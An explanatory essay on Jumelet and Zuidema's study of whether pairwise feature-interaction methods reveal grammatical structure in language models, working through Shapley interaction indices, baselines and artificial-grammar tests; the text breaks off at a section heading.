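# Jaap Jumelet and Willem Zuidema on feature interactions and linguistic structure in language models

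## The question: can a model's grammar be seen in how words act together?

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the words around them. It produces mostly grammatical text without being given rules of grammar. In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) asked whether the grammar a network has learned can be seen in how pairs of input words jointly affect its output. They compared seven methods for measuring these effects, first on small networks that had learned artificial grammars and then on a larger model of English. With the right settings, several methods recovered the artificial rules perfectly. On English, the measured effects matched grammar better than chance, but much less closely.

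Jaap Jumelet led the work as a doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam, and Willem Zuidema supervised both the paper and the doctorate. In his thesis, *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which includes the paper as a chapter, Jumelet dates the start of the study to 2021. At that time, feature attribution dominated interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs. Tracing a computation through a network's individual components, now a popular approach, had hardly begun.

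### Scores for single words

A feature is one unit of a model's input, here a word or a symbol. Feature attribution scores how much each feature contributed to a particular output. Jumelet uses the example "The keys to the cabinet", after which a model that has learned English should choose "are" over "is" because the verb has to agree with "keys". An attribution method gives "keys" a positive score for this choice and "cabinet", the singular noun next to the verb, a negative one.

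Most attribution methods compute such scores by removing a feature and measuring how the output changes. Deleting a word can leave a string unlike anything the model has seen, so researchers usually replace the word with something neutral, called the baseline.

The result is a list with one number per word, which leaves out how the words act together. Suppose two models rate the sentiment of film reviews, with positive numbers for praise, and both are given the phrase "not bad". The outputs below are invented.

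| Words present | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" alone | −0.2 | 0.9 |
| "bad" alone | −1 | 0.1 |
| both | +1 | +1 |

In model A, adding "bad" to an empty input changes the output by −1, but adding it when "not" is already there moves the output from −0.2 to +1, a contribution of +1.2. An attribution method has to give each word a single score, and a common choice is the average of the two contributions, which is 0.1 for "bad". The contributions of "not" are −0.2 and +2, so its score is 0.9. Model B gets exactly the same scores, although in model B the two words don't interact and "not" is simply a positive word. The scores therefore don't show that model A has learned something about negation that model B hasn't.

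The models differ in how the two words interact. The interaction is the part of the words' joint effect that is not the sum of their separate effects. It is calculated as a second difference, which is the output with both words, minus the output without the first, minus the output without the second, plus the output without either. This is 1 − (−1) − (−0.2) + 0 = 2.2 for model A and 1 − 0.1 − 0.9 + 0 = 0 for model B.

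*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) shows the same problem in an actual network, built to compute exclusive-or, a function whose output is high when exactly one of two switches is on. Integrated Gradients, a widely used attribution method, gave the same scores when both switches were on as when both were off. The paper's own interaction method distinguished the two cases by finding, when both switches were on, a negative interaction that cancels the two positive effects.

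They also tried the sentence "this movie was not bad" on two real sentiment models. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A simpler network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. Its interactions were mostly negative, including those between "movie" and "not" and between "movie" and "bad". This is only one sentence, chosen as an illustration, but the pair scores explain why one model gets it right and the other gets it wrong.

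Jumelet and Zuidema call procedures that produce such scores feature interaction detection and attribution methods, or FIDAMs. "Interaction method" will do here.

### From interaction to grammar

Linguists describe the structure of sentences in two common ways, and the paper uses both. Jurafsky and Martin (2021), in *Constituency Parsing*, associate the first with context-free grammars, which are sets of rewriting rules. A few rules are enough to produce "the keys to the cabinet" (NP stands for noun phrase, PP for prepositional phrase and N for noun):

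- NP → NP PP
- NP → the N
- PP → to NP
- N → keys, or N → cabinet

The derivation starts with NP. The first rule turns it into NP PP, the second and fourth turn the new NP into "the keys", and the rest turn PP into "to the cabinet". "Context-free" means that a rule applies to its symbol regardless of the surrounding symbols. Because NP appears on both sides of the first rule, phrases can nest inside phrases without limit. In a probabilistic context-free grammar, or PCFG, each rule also has a weight, which a computer can use to generate random strings. Jumelet and Zuidema generated their artificial languages from PCFGs.

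A dependency parse links each word to another word, its head, except for one word at the top. It doesn't group words into phrases. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up*, use the sentence "Socrates asked the student trick questions". The top word is "asked", and "Socrates", "student" and "questions" all depend on it. "The" depends on "student", and "trick" on "questions". The number of links between two words gives their syntactic distance. "Trick" is one link from "questions", two from "asked" and four from "the", even though "the" is only two positions away.

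Language is hierarchical, with small parts combining into larger ones. A model that handles this hierarchy has to combine parts too, and because combining them involves more than adding up their separate effects, it should produce interactions. Looking at which words interact may therefore reveal the structure.

The middle of this argument is solid, as a tiny language shows. Its strings have two letters and are correct only if the letters match, so aa and bb are correct and ab and ba are wrong. If a model adds up a separate effect for each letter in each position, its outputs for aa and bb always have the same sum as its outputs for ab and ba, because each pair contains each letter once in each position. The model therefore cannot score both correct strings above both wrong ones. Without interaction it cannot learn even this rule, let alone agreement between a subject and a distant verb.

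The last step is an assumption, because a model can need some interactions without its strongest ones falling on the pairs that grammar links. For English, Jumelet and Zuidema explicitly assume that a word should interact strongly with its head (they call it the parent), and they add that other interactions probably play a role as well. For example, as Saphra and Lopez point out, the idiom "piece of cake" has a meaning that its words do not have separately, so one would expect them to interact strongly for reasons that have little to do with syntax. A network that adds up the effects of its words and then squashes the total into a probability will also usually show some interaction between all of them, whatever the grammar.

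### Earlier evidence

Before 2023, there was some evidence from LSTMs on whether interactions follow syntax in practice. An LSTM is an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary called the hidden state. In *Beyond Word Importance*, Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018) developed a way to split an LSTM's output into the part due to a given phrase alone and the part that involves anything else. They used this to measure negation by taking the score of a phrase such as "isn't a bad film" and subtracting the scores of the negation word and the phrase it negates, which is close to the second difference in the "not bad" example. Across a large set of film reviews, the resulting values clearly separated negations that turned a phrase positive from those that turned it negative.

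Saphra and Lopez used this method to study syntax. They measured the interaction between two words as the size of the difference, relative to the whole, between the part of the hidden state due to both words together and the sum of the parts due to each. They trained a one-layer LSTM on Wikipedia text and applied the measure to English sentences with dependency parses.

Jumelet and Zuidema first found that words interact more when they are close together. Words also tend to be close to their grammatical heads, so an effect of proximity could be mistaken for an effect of grammar. They therefore compared only pairs at the same distance in the sentence, and separated word classes that readily admit new members, such as nouns, from those that do not, such as prepositions. Interaction still broadly declined as the number of dependency links between two words grew, and the trend was clearer for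 words further apart in the sentence.

That supports the idea, but only for averages over many pairs in one small network. It also concerns the hidden state, parts of which may never affect the output. Jumelet and Zuidema measured interactions on the output itself. They left this family of methods out of their comparison because, they wrote, it allows only contiguous groups of words to interact. That seems wrong for Saphra and Lopez's study, which scored pairs of words that were not neighbours.

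### Why not train a probe?

The best-known way of looking for syntax in a language model examines the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent words inside the model, rather than how words act together. In *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, Hewitt and Manning (2019) trained a small extra model, the structural probe, on sentences parsed by people. The probe searches for one linear transformation, the same for all sentences, after which the squared distance between two word vectors matches the number of dependency links between the words. In "The chef who went to the store was out of food", for example, "chef" is one link from "was" and should end up near it, while "store" is four links away and should end up further off. Joining the nearest words then gives a tree. Hewitt and Manning found such transformations for the language models ELMo and BERT, but not for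 the simpler representations they used as controls.

Hewitt (2019) concedes in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* that a structural probe can only show whether a model encodes something in a form the probe can extract. Jumelet similarly points out that a model may not use the information that can be decoded from it. For example, a probe could find a syntax tree in the vectors that has no influence on any prediction.

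Jumelet and Zuidema hope that interactions will reveal structure "in a more direct way". Direct here means that no extra model has to be trained on parsed sentences, and that an interaction measured on the output cannot come from information the model encodes but doesn't use. The hope seems reasonable to me, but one still has to choose a baseline and a formula, and different choices give different interactions.

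### Which scores to believe

This makes it important to know which scores to trust. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities of an explanation. It is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could trust the model when the explanation looked sensible, but the highlighted words would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A judge who relies on a model to predict reoffending could do serious harm by mistaking a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's real reasoning.

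Attribution methods can give very different scores, so the choice between them matters. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) used several methods to rank the words of the same inputs by importance, and compared the rankings with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. For DistilBERT on film-review sentences, the methods Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT correlated at 0.05, which means they put a given pair of words in the same order about 52 or 53 times in a hundred, compared with 50 by chance. Integrated Gradients and a method derived from it reached 0.50, so agreement may reflect the methods' common origin more than the model's behaviour. Interaction methods build on the same principles and have more room for error, because a ten-word sentence has 45 pairs to score instead of ten words.

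Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using agreement between methods to validate attention-based explanations, and should have people check whether explanations match human intuition. Jacovi and Goldberg would call that a test of plausibility. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness, because anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human labels.

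This objection also applies to checking interactions against a parse. A dependency parse records how linguists analyse a sentence, and a method could match it well without reflecting what the model computes. Jumelet and Zuidema therefore started with what they call grey-box models, which are networks trained until they make no errors on a task that, as far as one can tell, can be solved only by using the rules of a known grammar. The grammar then stands in for the model's own reasoning, so if a method misses the grammar's links, the method is probably at fault. For English there is no such guarantee, so a poor match may mean that the method has failed or that the model relies on something other than dependency structure.

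## How the interaction between two inputs is measured

Jumelet and Zuidema characterise each interaction method by how it removes a feature and how it turns the resulting changes in output into a score. They extended a scheme that Ian Covert and colleagues had developed for single-feature attribution. The two choices are largely independent, so combining them in different ways yields new methods, including many of those in the paper. At the same time, Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld developed a related framework in *The Weighted Möbius Score* (2023), which expresses many attribution and interaction methods as weighted sums of the same basic terms.

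In the formulas below, f is the network's output, x is an input with n features, and N is the set of all its features. S is the set of features kept and R is the set removed. v(S) is the output with only the features in S kept, so v(N) is the output on the full input.

### Removing a word

Deleting "is" from "This movie is great", an example from Jumelet, leaves the ungrammatical "This movie great". A static baseline x′ puts something fixed in the gap instead:

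v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R)

Jumelet and Zuidema tried a vector of zeros and the padding token (a filler symbol that brings inputs to equal length). For artificial languages, they also tried a fixed mapping from each symbol to another. For brackets, this mapping changes the type but keeps the direction, so "(" becomes "[" and ")" becomes "]".

Zeros and padding can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data. Training does little to determine the output for such inputs, so the output may change because the input is strange and not because the word is missing. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, altered up to half the tokens in film-review sentences and counted an altered sentence as abnormal if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. For an instruction-tuned version of the language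 model Gemma-2b, 97 to 100% of sentences were abnormal after an "unknown" symbol replaced the chosen tokens, and 20 to 81% were abnormal after the tokens were deleted. For a Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the reviews, the figure never exceeded 2.3%. Jumelet and Zuidema trained or fine-tuned all their models for the task at hand, so this problem may have affected their results less, although a normal likelihood doesn't guarantee a meaningful output.

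Another option is to fill the gap with real words, drawn at random, and average the outputs. There are two versions:

- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)], where the replacements X_R are drawn without regard to the words that remain.
- Observational: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) given x_S], where the replacements have to fit the words that remain.

For the interventional version, Jumelet and Zuidema sampled each replacement symbol according to its overall frequency, according to its frequency at that position, or jointly with the other replacements, so that they all came from one real string. For the observational version, their artificial grammars were small enough that they could generate every string up to a certain length and sample from those that shared the remaining symbols. The observational version would need a second language model to propose fitting words in English.

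Researchers disagree about whether replacements should depend on the remaining words. Suppose a model classifies sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, and we remove "keys" from "The keys to the cabinet are rusty". Interventional sampling might insert "dog", which doesn't agree with "are". Observational sampling would mostly insert plural nouns, so the sentence would stay grammatical and "keys" would seem to contribute little, even if the model had used it. Jumelet and Zuidema cite Dominik Janzing and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that conditioning on the remaining features is fundamentally wrong because removing a feature should break its dependence on them. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee had earlier sampled without conditioning because this approximates the observational version with less computation.

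The objection matters especially for grammar, which consists of dependencies between words. If every replacement restored a well-formed string, a perfect recogniser would output 1 whatever was removed, and all interactions would be zero. Including corrupted strings among the samples avoids this. But interventional sampling reintroduces the unnatural inputs, and the observational version came close to a perfect result in the bracket experiments.

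Finally, expected baselines average the scores instead of the outputs. Each baseline is a whole string x′ from a collection D, and the interaction Γ between features i and j is

Γ(i, j) = E[Γ(i, j; x′)], with x′ drawn from D

Jumelet and Zuidema took baselines from two collections, one of well-formed strings and one of corrupted strings. If a score is a weighted sum of outputs, averaging the outputs before computing the score gives the same result as averaging the scores afterwards, so an expected baseline is equivalent to joint interventional sampling from the same collection. The order matters for Archipelago because it squares some of its terms.

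### Counting the effect

Group Ablation removes both features and records the drop in output:

Γ(i, j) = v(N) − v(N without i and j)

This drop mixes the separate effects of i and j with their interaction. It equals the loss from removing i alone, plus the loss from removing j alone, minus the second difference. In the earlier "not bad" example, each sentiment model outputs 1 with both words and 0 with neither, so Group Ablation gives 1 for both models, although the words interact only in model A.

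Archipelago works in two steps. It first looks for interacting pairs by computing the second difference twice, once with all other features present and once with none. As Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld show, the detection score is the average of the two squares, divided by the squared distances of the two features from their baselines. Archipelago then groups interacting features into sets, with each feature in only one set, and scores a set I by keeping it and removing everything else:

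Γ(I) = f(x_I, x′_R) − f(x′)

The detection step isolates the interaction, but this final score again includes the separate effects.

The Shapley interaction indices, SII and STII, avoid the mixture by averaging the second difference itself. They extend the Shapley value, a single-feature score from game theory. To compute a Shapley value, one adds the features to an empty input in random order and averages how much the output changes when the feature in question arrives. For a pair, let T be a set of other features already in place, with t members, and let δ(T) be the second difference in that context:

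δ(T) = v(T with i and j) − v(T with i) − v(T with j) + v(T)

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, which introduced STII, give formulas for both indices. For pairs they become:

- SII(i, j) = Σ δ(T) · t!(n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)!
- STII(i, j) = Σ δ(T) · 2 / (n · C(n − 1, t))

Both sums run over every subset T of the other features, and C(n − 1, t) is the number of ways to choose t items from n − 1. The weights in each sum add up to 1. SII gives every context size the same total weight, while STII gives more weight to small contexts. Most of the input in small contexts has been replaced with the baseline, so a poor baseline should distort STII more than SII.

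### The brackets in "([])"

The string "([])" shows what these averages add to single-feature scores. Suppose a perfect recogniser outputs 1 for correctly nested brackets and 0 for anything else, and removing a bracket means replacing it with a baseline bracket of the other type. Removing the first bracket gives "[[])", which is incorrectly nested. Removing any other single bracket also breaks the nesting, so each removal lowers the output by 1 and all four brackets get the same score.

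Removing both members of a matching pair leaves a correct string, either "[[]]" or "(())", and removing all four brackets gives "[()]", which is also correct. The output is 0 for every other removal. The Shapley values must add up to the output on the full string minus the output on the baseline, which is 1 − 1 = 0. The four brackets play equivalent roles, so each Shapley value is 0. Single-feature scores therefore do not show which brackets belong together.

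With both inner brackets in place, the strings "([])", "[[])", "([]]" and "[[]]" give outputs of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The second difference for the outer pair, "(" and ")", is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 2. The table gives the result for each context, next to that for "(" and "[", which don't match.

| Other brackets in place | "(" and ")" | "(" and "[" | SII weight | STII weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
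| neither | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| only the first | 0 | −1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| only the second | 0 | −1 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The weighted sums are:

- SII, matching: 2/3 + 0 + 0 + 2/3 = 4/3
- SII, not matching: 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 1/3 = 1/3
- STII, matching: 1 + 0 + 0 + 1/3 = 4/3
- STII, not matching: 1/2 − 1/6 − 1/6 + 1/6 = 1/3

By symmetry, the inner pair also scores 4/3, and the other three non-matching pairs score 1/3. Both indices recover the structure, which the Shapley values do not.

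Non-matching pairs get nonzero scores because one mismatch anywhere makes the whole string wrong, so the effect of each bracket depends on all the others. If the network instead output the number of correct pairs, the interactions in non-matching pairs would be exactly zero. Interactions depend on how the output expresses the grammar, so the pairs that score highest are what matter.

The scores depend just as much on the baseline. If we replaced each removed bracket with a blank that the recogniser always rejected, the output would be 1 only for the intact string, and all six pairs would get an SII score of 1/3.

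With the swapped brackets as the baseline, Group Ablation gives matching pairs a score of 0 and all other pairs a score of 1, although matching pairs should score higher. Because removing any one bracket has the same effect here, a low score means a strong interaction. Jumelet and Zuidema report that Group Ablation ranks the matching brackets perfectly with this baseline, which fits their formula only if they treated low scores as strong interactions.

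STII has a property called efficiency, which SII lacks. Its scores for single features and pairs add up to the output minus the baseline output. In STII, a single feature's score is the change from adding it to an empty input, which is −1 for each of the four brackets. The six pair scores add up to 4, so the total is 0, as efficiency requires. With SII, the single scores are the Shapley values, which are all 0, and the total is 4. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that SII can exaggerate interactions or give them seemingly wrong signs because it lacks efficiency. Efficiency matters less for ranking pairs within one string.

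### Measures based on derivatives

The remaining three measures use tiny changes to the numbers that represent a word. A second derivative measures how far the effect of a small change in one input depends on another input, and the Hessian is the table of all these derivatives. As an interaction score, the paper defines

Γ(i, j) = [∂²f / ∂x_i ∂x_j]²

Hessian×Input also multiplies the second derivatives by the input values, as a common attribution method does with first derivatives. Neither measure needs a baseline. Both describe only how the output changes very close to the input. If the network's output strongly favors one answer, it may be almost constant there, so the derivatives are near zero even if removing a word would reverse the answer. This problem is known as saturation.

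Integrated Hessians deals with this by following a straight path from a baseline to the input. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which averages the first derivative along the path and multiplies it by the distance between the feature and its baseline. Applying this procedure to its own result gives the contribution of feature i to the contribution of feature j. For two different features, it works out as

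Γ(i, j) = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) / ∂x_i ∂x_j dα dβ

where α and β run from 0 to 1. In practice, a sum over points on the path replaces the integrals. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, describes Integrated Hessians as the continuous analogue of STII, but the numbers can differ. If f is the product of two inputs, both 1 with baseline 0, the second difference is 1. Integrated Hessians gives 1/4 for i on j, 1/4 for j on i, and 1/4 for each feature's interaction with itself.

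Jiang and Steinert-Threlkeld point out that derivative methods also need a sufficiently smooth network. Many networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere, however strongly their inputs interact.

### The cost, and ways around it

Computing SII and STII exactly requires the model's output for every subset of the features, which takes 2ⁿ runs for n features. A 14-token sentence takes 16,384 runs and a 20-token sentence over a million, and sampling baselines multiplies these numbers. Group Ablation needs only 92 runs for all pairs of 14 tokens. Jumelet and Zuidema limited their English sentences to 14 tokens so that they could compute the indices exactly, and wrote that better approximations are a necessary step towards larger models.

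Analysing fewer words would save work. Dhamdhere and colleagues preselected features with high attribution scores, but this method would give no reason to select any bracket in "([])", where all the Shapley values are zero. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) suggests leaving uninformative words, such as stop words, permanently in place. Stop words are very common words like "the" and "to", which a study of grammar can hardly ignore.

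More ambitious methods keep all the features and assume that only a few interactions matter. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) writes the output as a sum of terms, one for each subset of features. Each term is a fixed positive or negative number that changes sign when an odd number of the subset's features are in place. For the recogniser and "([])", only four of the 16 terms are nonzero. They are the terms for the empty set, the two matching pairs and the whole string, and each has size 1/4. SPEX assumes that most terms are negligible and that the large ones involve few features. It chooses which inputs to run using an error-correcting code, of the kind used to recover messages from noisy transmissions, and decodes the outputs to find the large terms.

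SPEX handles about 1,000 features, while earlier interaction indices handled about 20. Kang and colleagues tested it on film reviews and on questions about long texts, using DistilBERT and a three-billion-parameter Llama model. It predicted the models' outputs under random masking up to 20% better than single-feature methods. In one input of 128 sentences, its top three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. But SPEX still needs around 20,000 model runs for 100 features, and it can fail if the interactions are not sparse.

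*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) offers some support for sparsity in large models, finding that only a small fraction of interactions were large and that most were close to zero. It also points to the Sparse Möbius Transform, a fast algorithm based on a different expansion. Kang and colleagues, several of whom had worked on that algorithm, report that it fails in practice because it amplifies noise.

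*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of model runs by a factor of about ten. It runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains a collection of decision trees to predict the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. A formula then converts the result into SII or STII. The method works best if interactions are hierarchical, that is, if a large interaction among several features comes with large terms for smaller subsets of those features. In sentiment and image-captioning tasks, over 80% of the relevant subsets were among the largest terms.

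Strict grammatical matching can violate this assumption. In "([])" with swapped brackets, the terms for the matching pairs are large but those for single brackets are zero, so a tree that splits on one feature at a time has no basis for choosing its first split. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that their trees do worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy. This may be less of a problem in English, where removing a single word often has an effect of its own.

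Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, address another weakness, which is that imitation trees give the trees' interactions rather than the model's. Their method, ProxySHAP, computes SII exactly for the trees and can then use the trees' remaining errors to correct the result. Across 54 datasets, including language tasks, it was more accurate than ProxySPEX, and it can handle thousands of features. However, the correction becomes noisier as inputs grow. Thies and colleagues recommend the correction mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, or for larger inputs when there are enough runs, so on long texts the scores may depend entirely on how well the trees imitate the model.

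## Tests on artificial grammars

Jumelet and Zuidema first tried the interaction methods on three artificial languages, where the grammar determines which symbols belong together. For each language, they used a PCFG to generate correct strings and changed them slightly to produce incorrect ones. They then trained a network on 80% of the strings to tell the two kinds apart, until it made no errors on these or on the remaining 20%. They measured the interactions in the trained network and checked whether the strongest ones were between symbols that the grammar links.

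The networks have one layer and 20 hidden units, small enough to make the many model runs practical. The published scores are for LSTMs, but transformers, the type of network behind current language models, gave similar results.

Networks trained in this way are grey boxes, whereas in a glass box someone has set every weight by hand. Jumelet and Zuidema argue that a network can reach perfect accuracy only by relying on the rules of the grammar, "without resorting to spurious heuristics". This is true for one of the three languages, but not for the bracket language.

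### Average Relative Rank

The score for a match between interactions and grammar is the Average Relative Rank, or ARR. For a string of n symbols, it is

ARR = (1 / |L|) · Σ R(i, j) / (n − 1)

where L is the set of linked pairs, |L| is their number, and the sum runs over all of them. R(i, j) is the rank of j among the interactions of i, from 0 for the weakest to n − 1 for the strongest. The ranks only reach n − 1 if a symbol's score with itself is included.

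Suppose a method gives the first bracket of "([])" a score of 0 with itself, 0.4 with "[", 0.1 with "]" and 0.3 with ")". From lowest to highest, these scores have ranks 0, 3, 1 and 2. The bracket's partner, ")", has rank 2 out of 3, so the relative rank is 2/3. If each of the other three brackets has its highest score with its partner, the average relative rank (ARR) is (2/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.92. Random scores give an ARR of about 0.5.

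ARR compares scores only within each symbol's own row. An ARR of 1 means that each linked symbol interacts most strongly with its partner, even if only slightly. Two irrelevant symbols could interact more strongly with each other without lowering the score, so a perfect ARR doesn't show that the linked symbols have the strongest interaction in the whole string, although Jumelet and Zuidema describe a perfect score on their first language that way.

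### The identity rule

In the first language, a string is correct if its first two symbols are the same, whatever follows. These two symbols are the only linked pair. For example, "aabcb" is correct, but changing its first symbol to "c" makes it incorrect. The corpus had 1,000 strings of up to 20 symbols, using an alphabet of three.

| Method | Well-formed samples | Corrupted samples | Zero baseline |
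| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SII | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| STII | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Integrated Hessians | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Group Ablation | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Archipelago | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The Hessian, which needs no baseline, scored 0.93, and Hessian×Input scored 0.66.

With a zero baseline, no method found the pair every time. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, gives an example of how zeros can have odd effects. The example uses an LSTM built by hand to imitate a simple machine that moves from state to state as it reads. Replacing a symbol with zeros sent this network back to its starting state, effectively erasing everything it had read before. The change in output then depended on how the network would classify the rest of the string alone, which has little to do with the missing symbol's importance.

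The perfect scores of SII and STII are expected, because the output of a recogniser for this language depends only on the first two symbols. The second difference is therefore zero for every pair that includes a later symbol, so only the first two symbols can interact.

Archipelago's jump from 0.24 to 1.00 is also easy to explain if we assume a recogniser that outputs 1 for correct strings and 0 for incorrect ones. Archipelago keeps a pair of symbols, replaces everything else and compares the result with the baseline string. If the baseline string is corrupted, the recogniser rejects it but accepts the version with the original first two symbols restored, so that pair scores 1. If the baseline string is well-formed, the recogniser accepts both versions, so the pair scores 0 and doesn't stand out.

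We can give these explanations only because we know the grammar. Someone studying an unknown language would have no obvious reason to prefer one kind of sample over another, and the wrong choice can lower a method's score from perfect to well below chance.

### Brackets and palindromes

The second language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly nested round and square brackets. Its grammar has four rules, each with probability 0.25:

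- S → [S]
- S → (S)
- S → SS
- S → nothing

Jumelet and Zuidema generated 15,000 strings of up to 20 brackets, nested at most four deep. They made incorrect strings by changing one bracket to any of the other three. Each linked pair consists of an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it.

| Method | Zero baseline | Bracket type swapped | Well-formed samples | Joint interventional | Observational |
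| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group Ablation | 0.684 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.956 |
| SII | 0.555 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 0.923 | 0.989 |
| STII | 0.583 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.952 | 0.991 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.591 | 0.837 | 0.723 | – | – |
| Archipelago | 0.466 | 0.528 | 0.250 | – | – |

Archipelago's best result was 0.554, with corrupted samples. The Hessian scored 0.413 and Hessian×Input 0.542, so the Hessian's good result on the identity rule did not carry over even to another artificial language.

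Swapping the bracket type works best, but it requires knowing the grammar in advance, and Jumelet and Zuidema point out that it has no clear equivalent in English. The observational baseline is more practical because it needs only the corpus, and SII and STII came close to perfect with it.

The third language consists of palindromes in which the second half uses capital letters, such as "abBA". Each letter is linked to its mirror image. There were 5,000 strings of up to 18 letters. With well-formed samples as baselines, Group Ablation and SII scored 1.000 and STII scored 0.999. All three reached 1.000 with joint interventional sampling. Replacing letters by a fixed mapping that preserves the palindrome, so that "abBA" becomes "cdDC", was less successful here, with scores of 0.980 for Group Ablation, 0.933 for SII and 0.921 for STII. With zeros as baselines, all three scored below 0.5.

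The best baseline therefore differs between languages, but on each language SII and STII do well with at least one baseline made of real symbols. It is less clear which of the two is better. With a baseline of zeros, STII did slightly better than SII on two languages and equally well on the third, although one might expect a poor baseline to hurt STII more because of its weights.

Archipelago and Integrated Hessians both scored 1.00 on the identity rule with one of the baselines, which contradicts the statement in Jumelet and Zuidema's conclusions that such methods "consistently fail" to find the correct interactions. The statement holds for the other two languages, where Integrated Hessians never scored above 0.837 and Archipelago never above 0.717.

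Integrated Hessians may do worse on these languages because it follows a path from the baseline to the input. Even if both are real strings, the points between them are mixtures of symbols, which did not occur in training. With the same baseline, SII and STII give the network only real symbols.

### Could a network pass by counting?

These tests assume that the networks learned the grammar, which is a safe assumption for the identity rule. The symbols after the first two are random in both correct and incorrect strings, so a network can classify every string correctly only by checking whether the first two match.

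A network could classify the Dyck-2 strings correctly without tracking the order or nesting of brackets. Let "(" count as 1, ")" as −1, "[" as 3 and "]" as −3. The values in any correctly nested string add up to 0, and changing any single bracket changes the total because the four values are all different. For example, "([])" gives 1 + 3 − 3 − 1 = 0, while "[[])" gives 3 + 3 − 3 − 1 = 2. A network that accepts a string only if the total is 0 would therefore make no errors on the training or test strings, but it would also accept incorrectly nested strings such as ")(" and "([)]". This objection follows from how Jumelet and Zuidema constructed their data, and does not come from a published critique.

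An LSTM could well find such a solution. *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) reports accuracies of 99.98 to 100% for LSTMs on strings with one type of bracket, which a single counter can handle. The LSTMs did poorly when they had to predict what could come next in strings with two types. That task requires something like a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one retrieved. The similar results for transformers do not rule out counting either. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that a transformer can count by giving equal attention to all the symbols it has read so far. But the models could probably have learned the true rule too, because nesting at most four deep requires only a limited memory.

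The interactions offer some evidence about which solution the network found. Swapping the type of the first and last brackets in "()()", which are not partners, gives "[)(]", which is incorrectly nested but has a total of 0. Swapping the type of the first two brackets, which are partners, gives "[]()", which also has a total of 0. A pure counter accepts both strings, and in general it cannot distinguish a bracket's partner from half of the brackets in the string. If we break these ties at random, the counter's expected ARR with SII and swapped brackets is 0.83 for strings of four brackets and 0.76 for strings of twenty. The reported score is 1.000, so the network seems to have learned more than counting.

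This argument is somewhat circular, because it uses a method's scores to justify the test of that method. It still has some value, because SII is calculated from the network's outputs, and a pure counter's outputs could not have produced a perfect score. But this does not establish that the network applies the nesting rule in general. A more direct test, which Jumelet and Zuidema do not report, would be to check whether the network rejects strings such as "([)]".

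Counting letters would also distinguish correct palindromes from corrupted ones if each corruption changes a single letter. A correct string has as many of each small letter as of the corresponding capital, and changing one letter makes those counts unequal. The perfect scores on this language are weaker evidence against counting, because a model that counts letters can identify the right partner whenever a letter occurs only once in each half.

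Perfect accuracy on the corpus also doesn't determine how the network responds to many of the strings used to compute SII and STII scores. Both methods require outputs for strings in which any subset of the symbols has been replaced. For example, replacing the first bracket of every pair in "()()()" gives "[)[)[)", which has three mismatches, whereas every incorrect string in the corpus is a single change away from a correct one. The identity rule doesn't have this problem, because mixing two strings of that language always gives another string of a familiar kind.

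Better incorrect strings would improve these tests. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating half of the incorrect strings at random. Because these are often too easy to recognise, it makes the other half by applying one or more random edits to correct strings, then checking that the results are incorrect. Two edits can turn "([])" into "([)]", which a model that only counts brackets would wrongly accept. However, the procedure is much more likely to make few edits than many, so for a test of nesting it would be safer to include such strings deliberately.

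### A puzzle in the Group Ablation scores

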